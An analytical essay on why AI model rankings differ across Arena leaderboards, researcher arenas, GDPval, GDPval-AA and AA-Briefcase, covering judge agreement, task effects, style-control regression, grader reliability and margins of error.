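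Judges agree less when there is less to check. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists compare research proposals written by AI, and two judges agreed on overall quality only 56.8 per cent of the time. The ranking was still stable, since rankings recalculated from a random half of the judges had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. The proposals came from 14 models and 10 agent systems of very unequal quality, with scores from 675 to 1294, so individual disagreements could easily cancel out.

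Voters on these arenas are all researchers, so comparing the arenas also gives a rough test of how the task affects rankings. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 105 people with experience writing AI papers to compare whole literature reviews on topics they knew. Three models appear on both LitReview Arena and SciArena.

| Model | SciArena: answering a question | LitReview Arena: writing a review |
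|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1061 | 400 |
| Grok 4 | 1045 | 799 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1003 to 1036, by version | 836 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on SciArena and LitReview Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are nearly level on SciArena, but Grok 4 leads by 399 points on LitReview Arena, which implies that it would win about 91 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three models are a small sample, and SciArena's voters come from many sciences, while LitReview Arena's voters work on AI. Still, a difference in taste between the two groups seems unlikely to explain so large a lead.

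The software around a model also affects its ranking. On Ideation Arena, DeepSeek V3.2 came seventh when it wrote proposals directly. With the same judges and topics, it came second and scored 177 points higher when run inside AI-Researcher, a system that makes the model revise its work in several rounds. The four other agent systems built on DeepSeek V3.2 all scored below the plain model. GDPval-AA also runs every model as an agent, so some of its differences from Arena's text ranking could come from the agent software alone.

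In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, a study by the data-labelling company Scale, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) linked 108,176 votes on the company's own arena to the voters' job titles. Profession helped predict which model a voter preferred, even after they accounted for the topic of the request. On coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did.

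The difference between professions is real but probably small. Gu and colleagues' test statistic was 393, compared with about 209 expected by chance, but with so many votes even slight preferences produce a clear result. Accounting for topic lowered the statistic to 305, about halfway to the chance level, so roughly half of the apparent difference came from professions asking about different subjects. Some of the rest may have the same cause, because the topics are broad. Within technology, for example, professionals asked more about servers and security, and other people asked more about AI models and spreadsheets.

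### Public votes on web pages and agent sessions

Arena's web-development board works like its text board, except that the models build a web page or application. Its agent board covers longer jobs in which a model uses tools, and scores each model by how far it is above or below the average. When Arena launched that board in June 2026, it based the scores on votes and on users' behaviour, including whether they downloaded the resulting files, expressed disapproval or asked the model to try again.

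The table shows five of the six leading models from the November comparison. Muse Wonder is left out because the web-development board lists only Muse Wonder Full, which may be a different model. The text and agent figures are from the last week of November, as IT之家 reported them. The web-development scores come from the ranking for 9–15 November in IT之家 (2026), which includes all five.

| Model | Text score | Web-development score | Agent score | GDPval-AA rating |
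|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1768 | +16.1% | 1733 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1815 | +19.1% | 1866 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 1838 | +27.4% | 1830 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | 1742 | +13.2% | 1767 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1483 | 1687 | +3.9% | 1856 |

The web-development and agent boards rank the five models in the same order, with Fable 5.2 first, followed by Opus 5.5, Carbon, Fable 5.1 and Kimi. Across these five models, that order is uncorrelated with the GDPval-AA order (tau of 0), while the text board's order is negatively correlated with it (tau of −0.3).

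Most of the improvement comes from Carbon. It ranks above every other model on the text board, but below Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in GDPval-AA and when the public judges web pages or agent sessions. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 on the text board implies that it would win 54 per cent of their decisive comparisons, while Fable 5.2's lead in web development implies that it would win 60 per cent there.

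Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows the same effect. It ranks outside the top fifteen on the text board, but in the last week of November it ranked third in web development and fifth on the agent board, both close to its fourth place in GDPval-AA.

Effort settings explain part of the change for Opus 5.5. Its text score is for "High", while its scores on the other boards are for "Max". The agent board also lists it at "High", where its score of +13.9 per cent puts it below Carbon. The comparison is cleaner for Fable 5.2, which runs at "Max" on both the text and agent boards and still moves from behind Carbon on the first to well ahead of it on the second.

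Kimi is the exception, ranking third in GDPval-AA but seventeenth on the web development board and twenty-fourth on the agent board. Its gap remains even when the public judges more demanding work. Its high GDPval-AA rank could still come from skill at office documents, which neither board focuses on, or from the model graders' preferences.

Rankings also depend on what the model has to produce, not only on the subject of the request. In early October, IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed the text board, its coding category and the web-development board for the same week. In the coding category, which covers ordinary chats about code, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, as it did on the full text board, and the top ten models were within 22 points of each other. In web development, where voters see a page they can use, Argon was not in the top four. GPT-6 Astra, which was ninth in the coding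 category and outside the text board's top ten, came second. The top four models alone were spread over 58 points.

This suggests another reason for the narrow spread at the top of the text board. Members of the public can separate leading models quite clearly when they have work they can test. In the November web-development ranking, Fable 5.2 and Kimi were 151 points apart, similar to the 133-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the six leading models in GDPval-AA.

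Moving from one Arena board to another mostly changes the task, but it also changes the judges somewhat, because Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests. People who ask for a working web application are presumably more likely to be developers than people who ask for a recipe.

The rankings don't have to diverge. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's text, code and agent boards and led all six of Artificial Analysis's new indices for fields such as law, finance and medicine. Those indices combine several benchmarks and are not expert-graded evaluations, but they show that one model can lead both with the public and on professional subjects.

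### Expert prompts and occupational categories

Arena also sorts its text votes by type of prompt. In November 2025 it added an expert category, which contains 5.5 per cent of prompts. It selects these for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Its older "hard" category contains about a third of prompts.

Arena is inconsistent about what makes a prompt expert. The announcement describes selecting prompts by their content. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* says the prompts come from "expert users", and an Arena help page attributes them to "expert contributors". None of them mentions checking anyone's qualifications. A difficult, specific question probably comes from someone who knows the subject, and the person who asks it also casts the vote, so the expert category changes the task and the voters at the same time.

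The effect on some models is large. *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025:

- Claude Opus 4.5 had a general score of 1460 and an expert score of 1545.
- Grok 4.1 had a general score of 1465 and an expert score of 1440.

Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Opus 4.5 on all prompts but 105 points behind on expert ones, which lowered its expected win rate from just over 50 per cent to 35 per cent. This pair is an extreme case, and Opus 4.5 gained the most of any model. Typical changes were smaller, with the median model that reasons before answering gaining 15 points on expert prompts and the median for other models being a loss of 9.

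These changes only partly match the GDPval-AA results. Anthropic's models gained 22 points on average, which fits their strong showing in GDPval-AA a year later. Google's models lost 15 on average, mainly because of its small open Gemma models. Gemini 3 Pro and the Gemini 2.5 models gained, so the expert category gives no reason to expect Carbon's low place in GDPval-AA.

The eight occupational categories arrived at the same time and cover software, writing, science, entertainment and media, business and finance, mathematics, law and government, and medicine. Arena assigns prompts to them by subject, so the earlier request for a letter to a landlord would presumably count as legal even if a tenant wrote it and judged the answers. Gu and colleagues found that, on Scale's platform, legal professionals wrote only 3.7 per cent of the prompts about law and policy, and health professionals wrote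 11 per cent of those about health. If Arena's users are similar, its legal and medical boards mostly reflect what the public thinks of legal and medical answers.

### Whether judges or tasks move ranks more

For a rough comparison, the five models in the November table form ten pairs, one of which is tied on the text board. In Jha's results, switching between crowd workers and experts changes the gap between two models, and these changes have a standard deviation equivalent to about 18 Arena points. If a change of judges had the same effect on these five models, it would be expected to reverse the order of one or two of the nine untied pairs. Moving from text to web development, with the public still voting, reversed three, and moving from text to GDPval-AA reversed six.

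On this evidence, changing the task shifts ranks more than changing the judges does. The margin is small for five models, but the researcher arenas also support this, with a reversal of nearly 400 points between two kinds of scientific writing. Task differences under public voting explain only part of the disagreement with GDPval-AA. Two of the six reversals also appear on the web-development board, and three of the remaining four involve Kimi.

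The estimate for judges could easily be too low for professional work, where public and professional verdicts may differ much more. The studies covered chat answers, research proposals and literature reviews, and most direct comparisons between the public and experts used chat answers that take a few minutes to check. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet or a misplaced microphone on a stage plan can take an hour to find, and someone outside the occupation may never find it.

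## Statistical correction for the style of answers

A long answer with headings and bullet points may beat a shorter one that is just as good. If some companies' models write this way more often than others, Arena's ranking partly measures layout. Arena uses style control to remove this effect from the scores. This could also bring Arena's ranking closer to the expert graders' ranking if experts care less about layout than the public does.

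### The regression

The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model and adds four terms, for differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. With the coefficients that LMSYS estimated, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (strength of A − strength of B) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

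The constant e is about 2.718. Strength is the Arena score on another scale, on which one unit equals about 174 points.

LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. The length term is:

length = normalise((tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B))

The length term divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, which makes the difference proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The other three terms apply the same formula to the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages.

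The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. It can separate them because the data include many comparisons of the same models, with answers of varying length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes that part of its success to length. The adjusted strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

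Suppose models A and B are equally strong and format their answers the same way, but A's answer has 400 tokens and B's has 200. The fraction is the difference in length divided by the total length, which is 200 / 600, or 0.33. LMSYS doesn't define the "normalise" step, but the usual choice is to divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the fraction varies across votes. If the standard deviation is also 0.33, the length term is 1 and s is 0.249. The longer answer then wins 56 per cent of decisive votes, an advantage of 43 Arena points. Without rescaling, it would win 52 per cent, an advantage of 14 points.

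An advantage of 43 points would matter a great deal on the November 2026 leaderboard, where 44 points separated first place from twenty-seventh.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary. But each coefficient in such a regression depends on which other variables are included. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

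### The August 2024 rankings

LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. As expected, the correction lowered GPT-4o-mini and raised the Claude models. Five models that had tied for sixth place in the uncorrected ranking were far apart in the corrected one.

| Model, sixth before correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
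|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August version) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Correcting for both length and formatting raised Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Correcting for length alone raised it only to fourteenth, but correcting for formatting alone raised it to eighth, so its plain layout seems to have lost it more votes than its brevity did. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version of the ranking.

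The changes were similar on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth.

These results show that style affected the ranking, but they are weak evidence that the corrected ranking was more accurate. LMSYS already had a suspicion about particular models, which the correction confirmed. An independent test would compare both rankings with judgements from people who had checked the answers.

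### Tone and emoji

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the method by adding terms for emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these terms included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Arena reported that positive tone still had a strong effect after it removed the formatting terms. This doesn't prove that tone and formatting have separate effects, because removing a related term can increase the estimated effects of those that remain, as happened with lists.

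Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena suggests the likely reason is that some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and prefer one that does. If so, a correction that removes the effect of a harsh tone also removes credit for following the user's request. This problem was harder to avoid because Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages and classify only the replies.

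### How Arena uses style control now

Arena's text ranking appears to use style control by default. In August 2025, Arena announced that its search ranking would default to Bradley–Terry without style control, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This exception implies that the chat ranking used style control. More recently, the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the top ten on Arena's site was missing from the style-controlled data, and Arena's staff updated the data to match.

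Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images, search and documents, but only one version of the web-development ranking. The dataset's description doesn't mention a separate version for tone, so it is unclear whether the current correction includes the 2025 extension.

The coefficients from 2024 may also be out of date. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 with others from April to July 2025. Answers had doubled in length, and the average number of bold passages had risen from 6 to 18. Doubling the length of every model's answers wouldn't change the length term, which depends only on proportions, but voters who like some detail may not keep rewarding more of it at the same rate.

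### Style effects on SEAL Showdown

According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), voters in Scale AI's arena, SEAL Showdown, are verified users of the company's own chat application, with one account each. The application occasionally interrupts an ordinary conversation to offer a blind comparison between the model in use and another one. Users can decline, but only before they see the answers. The voters' median age is 31, nearly nine in ten have attended college, and about 60 per cent took part in three comparisons or fewer.

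These voters also favour long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 per cent of votes, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Assuming the side an answer appears on doesn't affect votes, the remaining 13 per cent were ties, and the longer answer won 77 per cent of decisive votes. In LMSYS's formula, with the standard deviation assumed earlier, length alone could never raise a win rate above 68 per cent. Some of the gap between 77 and 68 per cent could arise because Scale's figures are raw win rates, which also reflect the quality of the models that write long answers.

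Scale's correction uses the plain difference in tokens, not a proportion, along with differences in formatting and in loading time. Its effects on the ranking of 20 September 2025 varied by feature:

| Model | Uncorrected | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
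| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length correction. For OpenAI's o3, the corrections cancelled out. It often answered in plain text without formatting, so correcting for formatting raised it to fifth place, but correcting for loading time lowered it to eleventh. With all three corrections it was ninth, the same as with none.

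Loading time is the most doubtful of the three features to treat as style. Voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. They may sometimes have been right, since the "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason at length before answering, beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. A correction for loading time treats part of that success as style.

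Caoui's study of Arena votes found that reasoning models were less popular than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to slow responses. That explanation is a guess, because the Arena data contain no response times. It also conflicts with the results from Scale, which did measure them.

### When the correction removes too much or too little

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was "still observational" and did not account for links between length and quality. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and may also be better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly. Such a trial could show some voters an answer and others a padded version with the same facts, so that any difference in votes would come from the padding.

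Without a trial, the regression cannot separate the effect of useful length from that of padding. In the letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, a paragraph that sets a deadline for the repair makes the letter longer and more effective, while a paragraph on the general importance of heating only makes it longer. Length can also be a sign of quality without causing it, if a model writes more on subjects where it performs well.

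Suppose voters' preference for length itself contributes 0.10 to the length coefficient, and the useful content that usually comes with longer answers contributes another 0.15. The regression would produce a single coefficient of 0.25, close to the one LMSYS published. The correction would then subtract 43 points from a model whose answers were typically one unit longer than its rivals', including 26 points that came from useful content.

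The correction can also be too small. If models tend to ramble on questions they can't answer well, their longest answers will often be their worst. Voters could then strongly prefer longer answers, but the poor quality of those answers would hide the preference. The estimated length coefficient would be close to zero, and models that pad every answer would keep most of their advantage.

A term for correctness would help separate these cases and might shrink the length coefficient, just as adding length shrank the coefficient for lists. But someone would have to check the answers, which takes far more work than counting tokens.

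Style control also applies one set of coefficients to every kind of request, although tastes vary by request. Caoui found that formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical advice. A single coefficient averages these differences, so it will be too high for some requests and too low for others. A model popular for one kind of request could therefore gain or lose from the correction for reasons unrelated to its answers.

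### Features the correction misses

The original style control has terms for only four features, and all four terms are zero when two answers have the same length and formatting. Suppose two letters to the landlord match in this way, but one cites a law that doesn't exist. If the tenant finds that letter more impressive and votes for it, the regression will count the vote towards the model's strength, just as it would if the law were real.

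The same applies to flattery and confidence. Caoui found that Arena voters preferred a positive tone, a category that includes remarks such as "insightful question", and strongly disliked tentative answers. Between the study's two periods, the share of positive answers rose from 12 to 18 per cent, and confident answers also became more common. The 2025 extension would remove some of the advantage of flattery, but it has no term for confidence. This omission could matter for expert judgement, since a lawyer may prefer an answer that admits the outcome depends on the tenancy agreement.

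Style control also omits some visible features. It has no term for tables, which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their answers and Anthropic's models rarely used. The original correction has no term for citations either, although voters on Search Arena reward citations even when they don't support the text.

### Whether style control narrows the gap with GDPval-AA

The Arena scores that had a tau of −0.4 with GDPval-AA in November 2026 were most likely already style-controlled. If so, correcting for length and formatting did not make the two rankings agree on the leading models.

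The style correction could still have narrowed the gap. Checking this would require the uncorrected scores for the same six models in the same week. Carbon already leads the other five on Arena, so if its uncorrected lead were larger, its pairs would be in the same order and tau might not change. The differences in points would be more informative than tau alone.

Earlier evidence suggests that the correction helps Anthropic's models relative to Google's. In Caoui's data, Google's models wrote some of the longest answers and Anthropic's wrote shorter ones. On SEAL Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 before the correction and behind it afterwards. In GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5.5 is well ahead of Carbon, so a similar effect in 2026 would bring Arena's ranking closer to GDPval-AA's, assuming the newer models' answers still differ in length in the same way. Even then, the rankings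 could move closer because models that write shorter chat answers happen to be good at office work, whether or not voters had good reasons to prefer the longer answers.

Differences in tone could account for some of what remains. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points on Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. If a fifth of Carbon's answers were very positive and all of Opus 5.5's were neutral, that alone could give Carbon a lead of about 20 points. This is only an illustration, because the 64 per cent is a raw win rate from older models, and Carbon may not be especially positive. But it shows that a modest difference in tone would be enough to change the order at the top.

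Professional graders also consider appearance, so a better correction for style would not necessarily bring Arena's ranking closer to theirs. An audio technician choosing between two accurate stage plans might prefer the one with a clearer layout. If professional graders reward good presentation as much as the public does, removing its effect from Arena scores would move the two rankings further apart.

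## What professional graders reward and how far they agree

In the first GDPval results, from September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven models with human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6 per cent, and stood out for its document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for its accuracy in following instructions and doing calculations, but its rate was 38.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

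The model with the stronger reputation for accuracy finished about nine points behind the one with the better layout. The two models also differed in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that graders put layout first.

### Results by file type

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) took these win rates from one of the paper's charts. The article gave no GPT-5 figures for PDFs or PowerPoint files, but Claude ranks ahead on both in the paper.

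| Type of deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | lower than Claude |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | lower than Claude |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suggests that models benefit from neat formatting in documents and slides, but are judged on writing and reasoning alone in plain text. The difference in results between formats is weak evidence for this, because the tasks differ too. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that text deliverables tend to come from different occupations. Text deliverables are also few, since PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" category account for more than 80 per cent of deliverables.

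Comparing the two models within one format is safer because both did the same tasks. GPT-5 leads by 8 points on plain text and Claude leads by 9 on spreadsheets, so something about producing files helped Claude. Layout is the obvious explanation, but the software each model ran with may also have contributed. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's app to include its new file-creation feature, and gave its own models a code tool and web search.

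### Why graders rejected the models' work

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons into categories. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions fully. Gemini and Grok frequently left out a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

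Each loss could have only one label, so if a grader complained about both a wrong total and a messy layout, only one complaint was counted. The categories therefore show what graders mentioned, but not how much weight they gave to accuracy and appearance.

Other professionals then rated how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were:

- About 48 per cent of ratings called the work acceptable but weaker than the human expert's.
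- About 26 per cent called it unfit for use.
- About 3 per cent called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.
- About 23 per cent disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work.

Roughly half of these losses were thus usable work that came second. The win-or-tie rate treats them the same as a wrong diagnosis.

### A prompt that improved the layout

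OpenAI also tested whether better instructions would help GPT-5. In the new prompt, it told the model to convert every page and slide into an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It also told the model not to use a special hyphen that some computers display badly, and to check its work against the request before submitting it.

The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its own pages rose from 15 to 97 per cent. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Human graders' preference for GPT-5 rose by 5 percentage points, more than half the gap between its original rate and Claude's.

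This is better evidence than the file-type results because the model and the tasks stayed the same. But layout probably explains only part of the gain. The prompt also asked for correct and complete work, and OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

Presentation can be part of what the client requested. One GDPval task asks a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii for a manual on booking guest accommodation, with screenshots, professional branding and a print-ready format. A manual full of black squares would not meet that request even if every step were correct. In a chat about the same booking system, headings and bold text may add nothing. Style control would remove their effect from an Arena score, but applying the same correction to GDPval would remove credit for something the client asked for.

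### Results from December 2025 to April 2026

Models have since moved well past the human experts on this measure. The later figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Results from | Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – | Professionals |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | Professionals |
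| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | Professionals |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | Professionals |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | – | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | – | Not stated |

At the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported a top result of about 74 per cent, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's score. They still listed failing to follow instructions as the most common problem across models.

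OpenAI said that expert human judges graded GPT-5.2 but didn't say who graded the later models. Professionals may well have graded those too, since OpenAI considers its automated grader a poor substitute for them. Because that is unconfirmed, the 2025 figures are stronger evidence of what experts prefer.

Ties account for much of the early progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, but clear wins rose by only 14. The other 18 points came from ties, which rose from about 3 per cent of comparisons to 21. GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate is barely higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's, but its clear-win rate is 10 points higher.

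Appearance still mattered to graders of these newer models. OpenAI quotes a GDPval judge who praised a deliverable's "surprisingly well designed layout" but also noticed minor errors. In a separate OpenAI test, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68 per cent of the time, which OpenAI attributes to better aesthetics, more visual variety and more effective use of generated images.

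### How often two graders agree

Even professionals in the same occupation often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement by scoring each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two graders is 1 when they give the same verdict, 0 when they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 when one gives a win and the other a tie. On this measure, human graders averaged 71 per cent agreement with each other. OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, averaged 66 per cent agreement with the human graders.

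Both numbers look better than they are because graders can agree by chance. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons. Two graders who each rejected its work at random 87.5 per cent of the time would agree on 78 per cent of comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²). For a model that wins half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent. The average across the five models whose rates the paper gives as numbers is about 59 per cent if ties count as wins.

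This may also help explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues' explanation is that weak work is easier to tell apart from a human expert's, and both explanations could be true.

For a single comparison, suppose there are no ties and each grader independently has the same chance, q, of giving the verdict that most professionals would give. Two graders agree if both give that verdict or neither does:

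q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

The solution is q ≈ 0.82, so about one verdict in six would go against the majority view. A majority vote of three such graders would match that view about 92 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would match it about 74 per cent of the time.

Professional graders disagree more on some comparisons than on others. Almost every accountant would reject a balance sheet that doesn't balance, but accountants could split evenly over which of two sound ones is better. In that case there may be no majority view, however many people grade the pair.

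The automated grader also agreed less with the experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. A company that used it to rank its own models against competitors' could get a biased result.

### What averaging removes

A win-or-tie rate is much more reliable than a single verdict because it combines 1,980 verdicts, nine on each of 220 tasks. These verdicts aren't independent, since three graders judge each deliverable and the model's three attempts at a task may share strengths and mistakes. Even if they were, a rate near 50 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±2.2 points.

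The agreement figure makes it possible to allow for this. For a model near 50 per cent, agreement goes from 50 by chance to 100 if graders always agree. Seventy-one is 42 per cent of the way, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between verdicts on the same deliverable. Each verdict shares its deliverable with two others and its task with six more, so the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 × (1 + 2 × 0.42 + 6r) / 1,980)

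Here r is the correlation between verdicts on different attempts at the same task. The paper doesn't report r, but it should lie between 0 and 0.42, which gives a margin between ±3.0 and ±4.6 points. This margin assumes the 220 tasks are a sample of a larger body of office work, so results would vary less if the evaluation were repeated on the same tasks.

Claude's nine-point lead over GPT-5 in 2025 is probably not due to chance. Some of the leads in 2026 are much smaller. Near 85 per cent, the margin of error shrinks to between ±2.1 and ±3.3 points if OpenAI used the same design and the correlations are similar. GPT-5.5 was 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and 2.6 ahead of its own more expensive Pro version, so the order of those three is uncertain. GPT-5.5's 17.6-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is secure.

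More grading reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove preferences that graders share. If nearly all professionals slightly favour attractive slides, the combined result of nine gradings will favour them too.

The same applies if graders can tell who made the work. In the GDPval samples, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person. A grader who recognised these patterns could favour a familiar product, or mark down anything that looked machine-made. Patwardhan and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened, so the margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty.

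### Separate scores for correctness, analysis and presentation

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test that scores presentation separately, which is one way to find out how much it matters. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey developed the test's 91 tasks, which come from four simulated projects lasting several weeks, in areas such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The model has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 source files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of them contradictory.

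Each deliverable gets three kinds of score:

- **Task success:** a list of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion.
- **Analytical quality:** a comparison with another model's deliverable for depth and rigour.
- **Presentation:** a comparison with another model's deliverable for professional appearance.

AI models grade the work, so the test shows whether these qualities produce different rankings, but not how a human professional would weigh them. As in GDPval-AA, one model from a panel of three gives each verdict. Artificial Analysis then converts the pass rates into ratings and combines all three scores into one.

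The components can rank leading models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol comes close second to Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Claude Fable 5 led overall because it passed 56 per cent of the checks, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 also led on analytical quality by 172 points, enough to win about 73 per cent of comparisons. A grader who judged mostly on appearance would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.6 Sol above Fable 5.

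Scores on the three components don't always diverge. A month earlier, Fable 5 led on task success and analysis, and Claude Opus 4.8, second overall, tied for the lead on presentation. Good models often do well on all three, so a preference for attractive work matters mainly when models are close in ability.

Even the best-looking work contained many mistakes. At launch, Fable 5 passed every check on only 3 per cent of tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks.

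Artificial Analysis also found that the models with the best presentation inspected their own pages most often. Fable 5 averaged 21 inspections per task, compared with 12 for Opus 4.8 and about 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Stronger models might both present their work better and check it more often, but the GPT-5 prompt experiment suggests that the checking itself helps.

### AA-Briefcase and the gap with Arena

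AA-Briefcase also provides a second assessment of the leading models from the November comparison. The table uses the ratings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* from early December 2026. The two tests use different scales, so only the order of the models and the distances between them can be compared.

| Model | GDPval-AA rating | AA-Briefcase rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1796 |
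| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1672 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 1781 |
| Muse Wonder | 1770 | 1659 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 | 1669 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, first on Arena's text ranking, isn't in AA-Briefcase's top fifteen. If it scored below the other five models, tau between AA-Briefcase and Arena is −0.4 for these six, the same as between GDPval-AA and Arena. AA-Briefcase checks correctness directly and its ranking still differs from Arena's, so the GDPval-AA result is less likely to come only from a preference for neat documents. The two tests aren't fully independent, though, because Artificial Analysis runs both and uses the same three models for their side-by-side comparisons.

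Kimi's position changes the most, from 10 points behind Opus 5.5 in GDPval-AA to 124 behind in AA-Briefcase. If the graders' taste in layout helped Kimi in GDPval-AA, that would explain its lower AA-Briefcase rating, but Kimi may just as well be worse at searching through thousands of files. The published ranking gives only the combined score, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Legal work with invented facts

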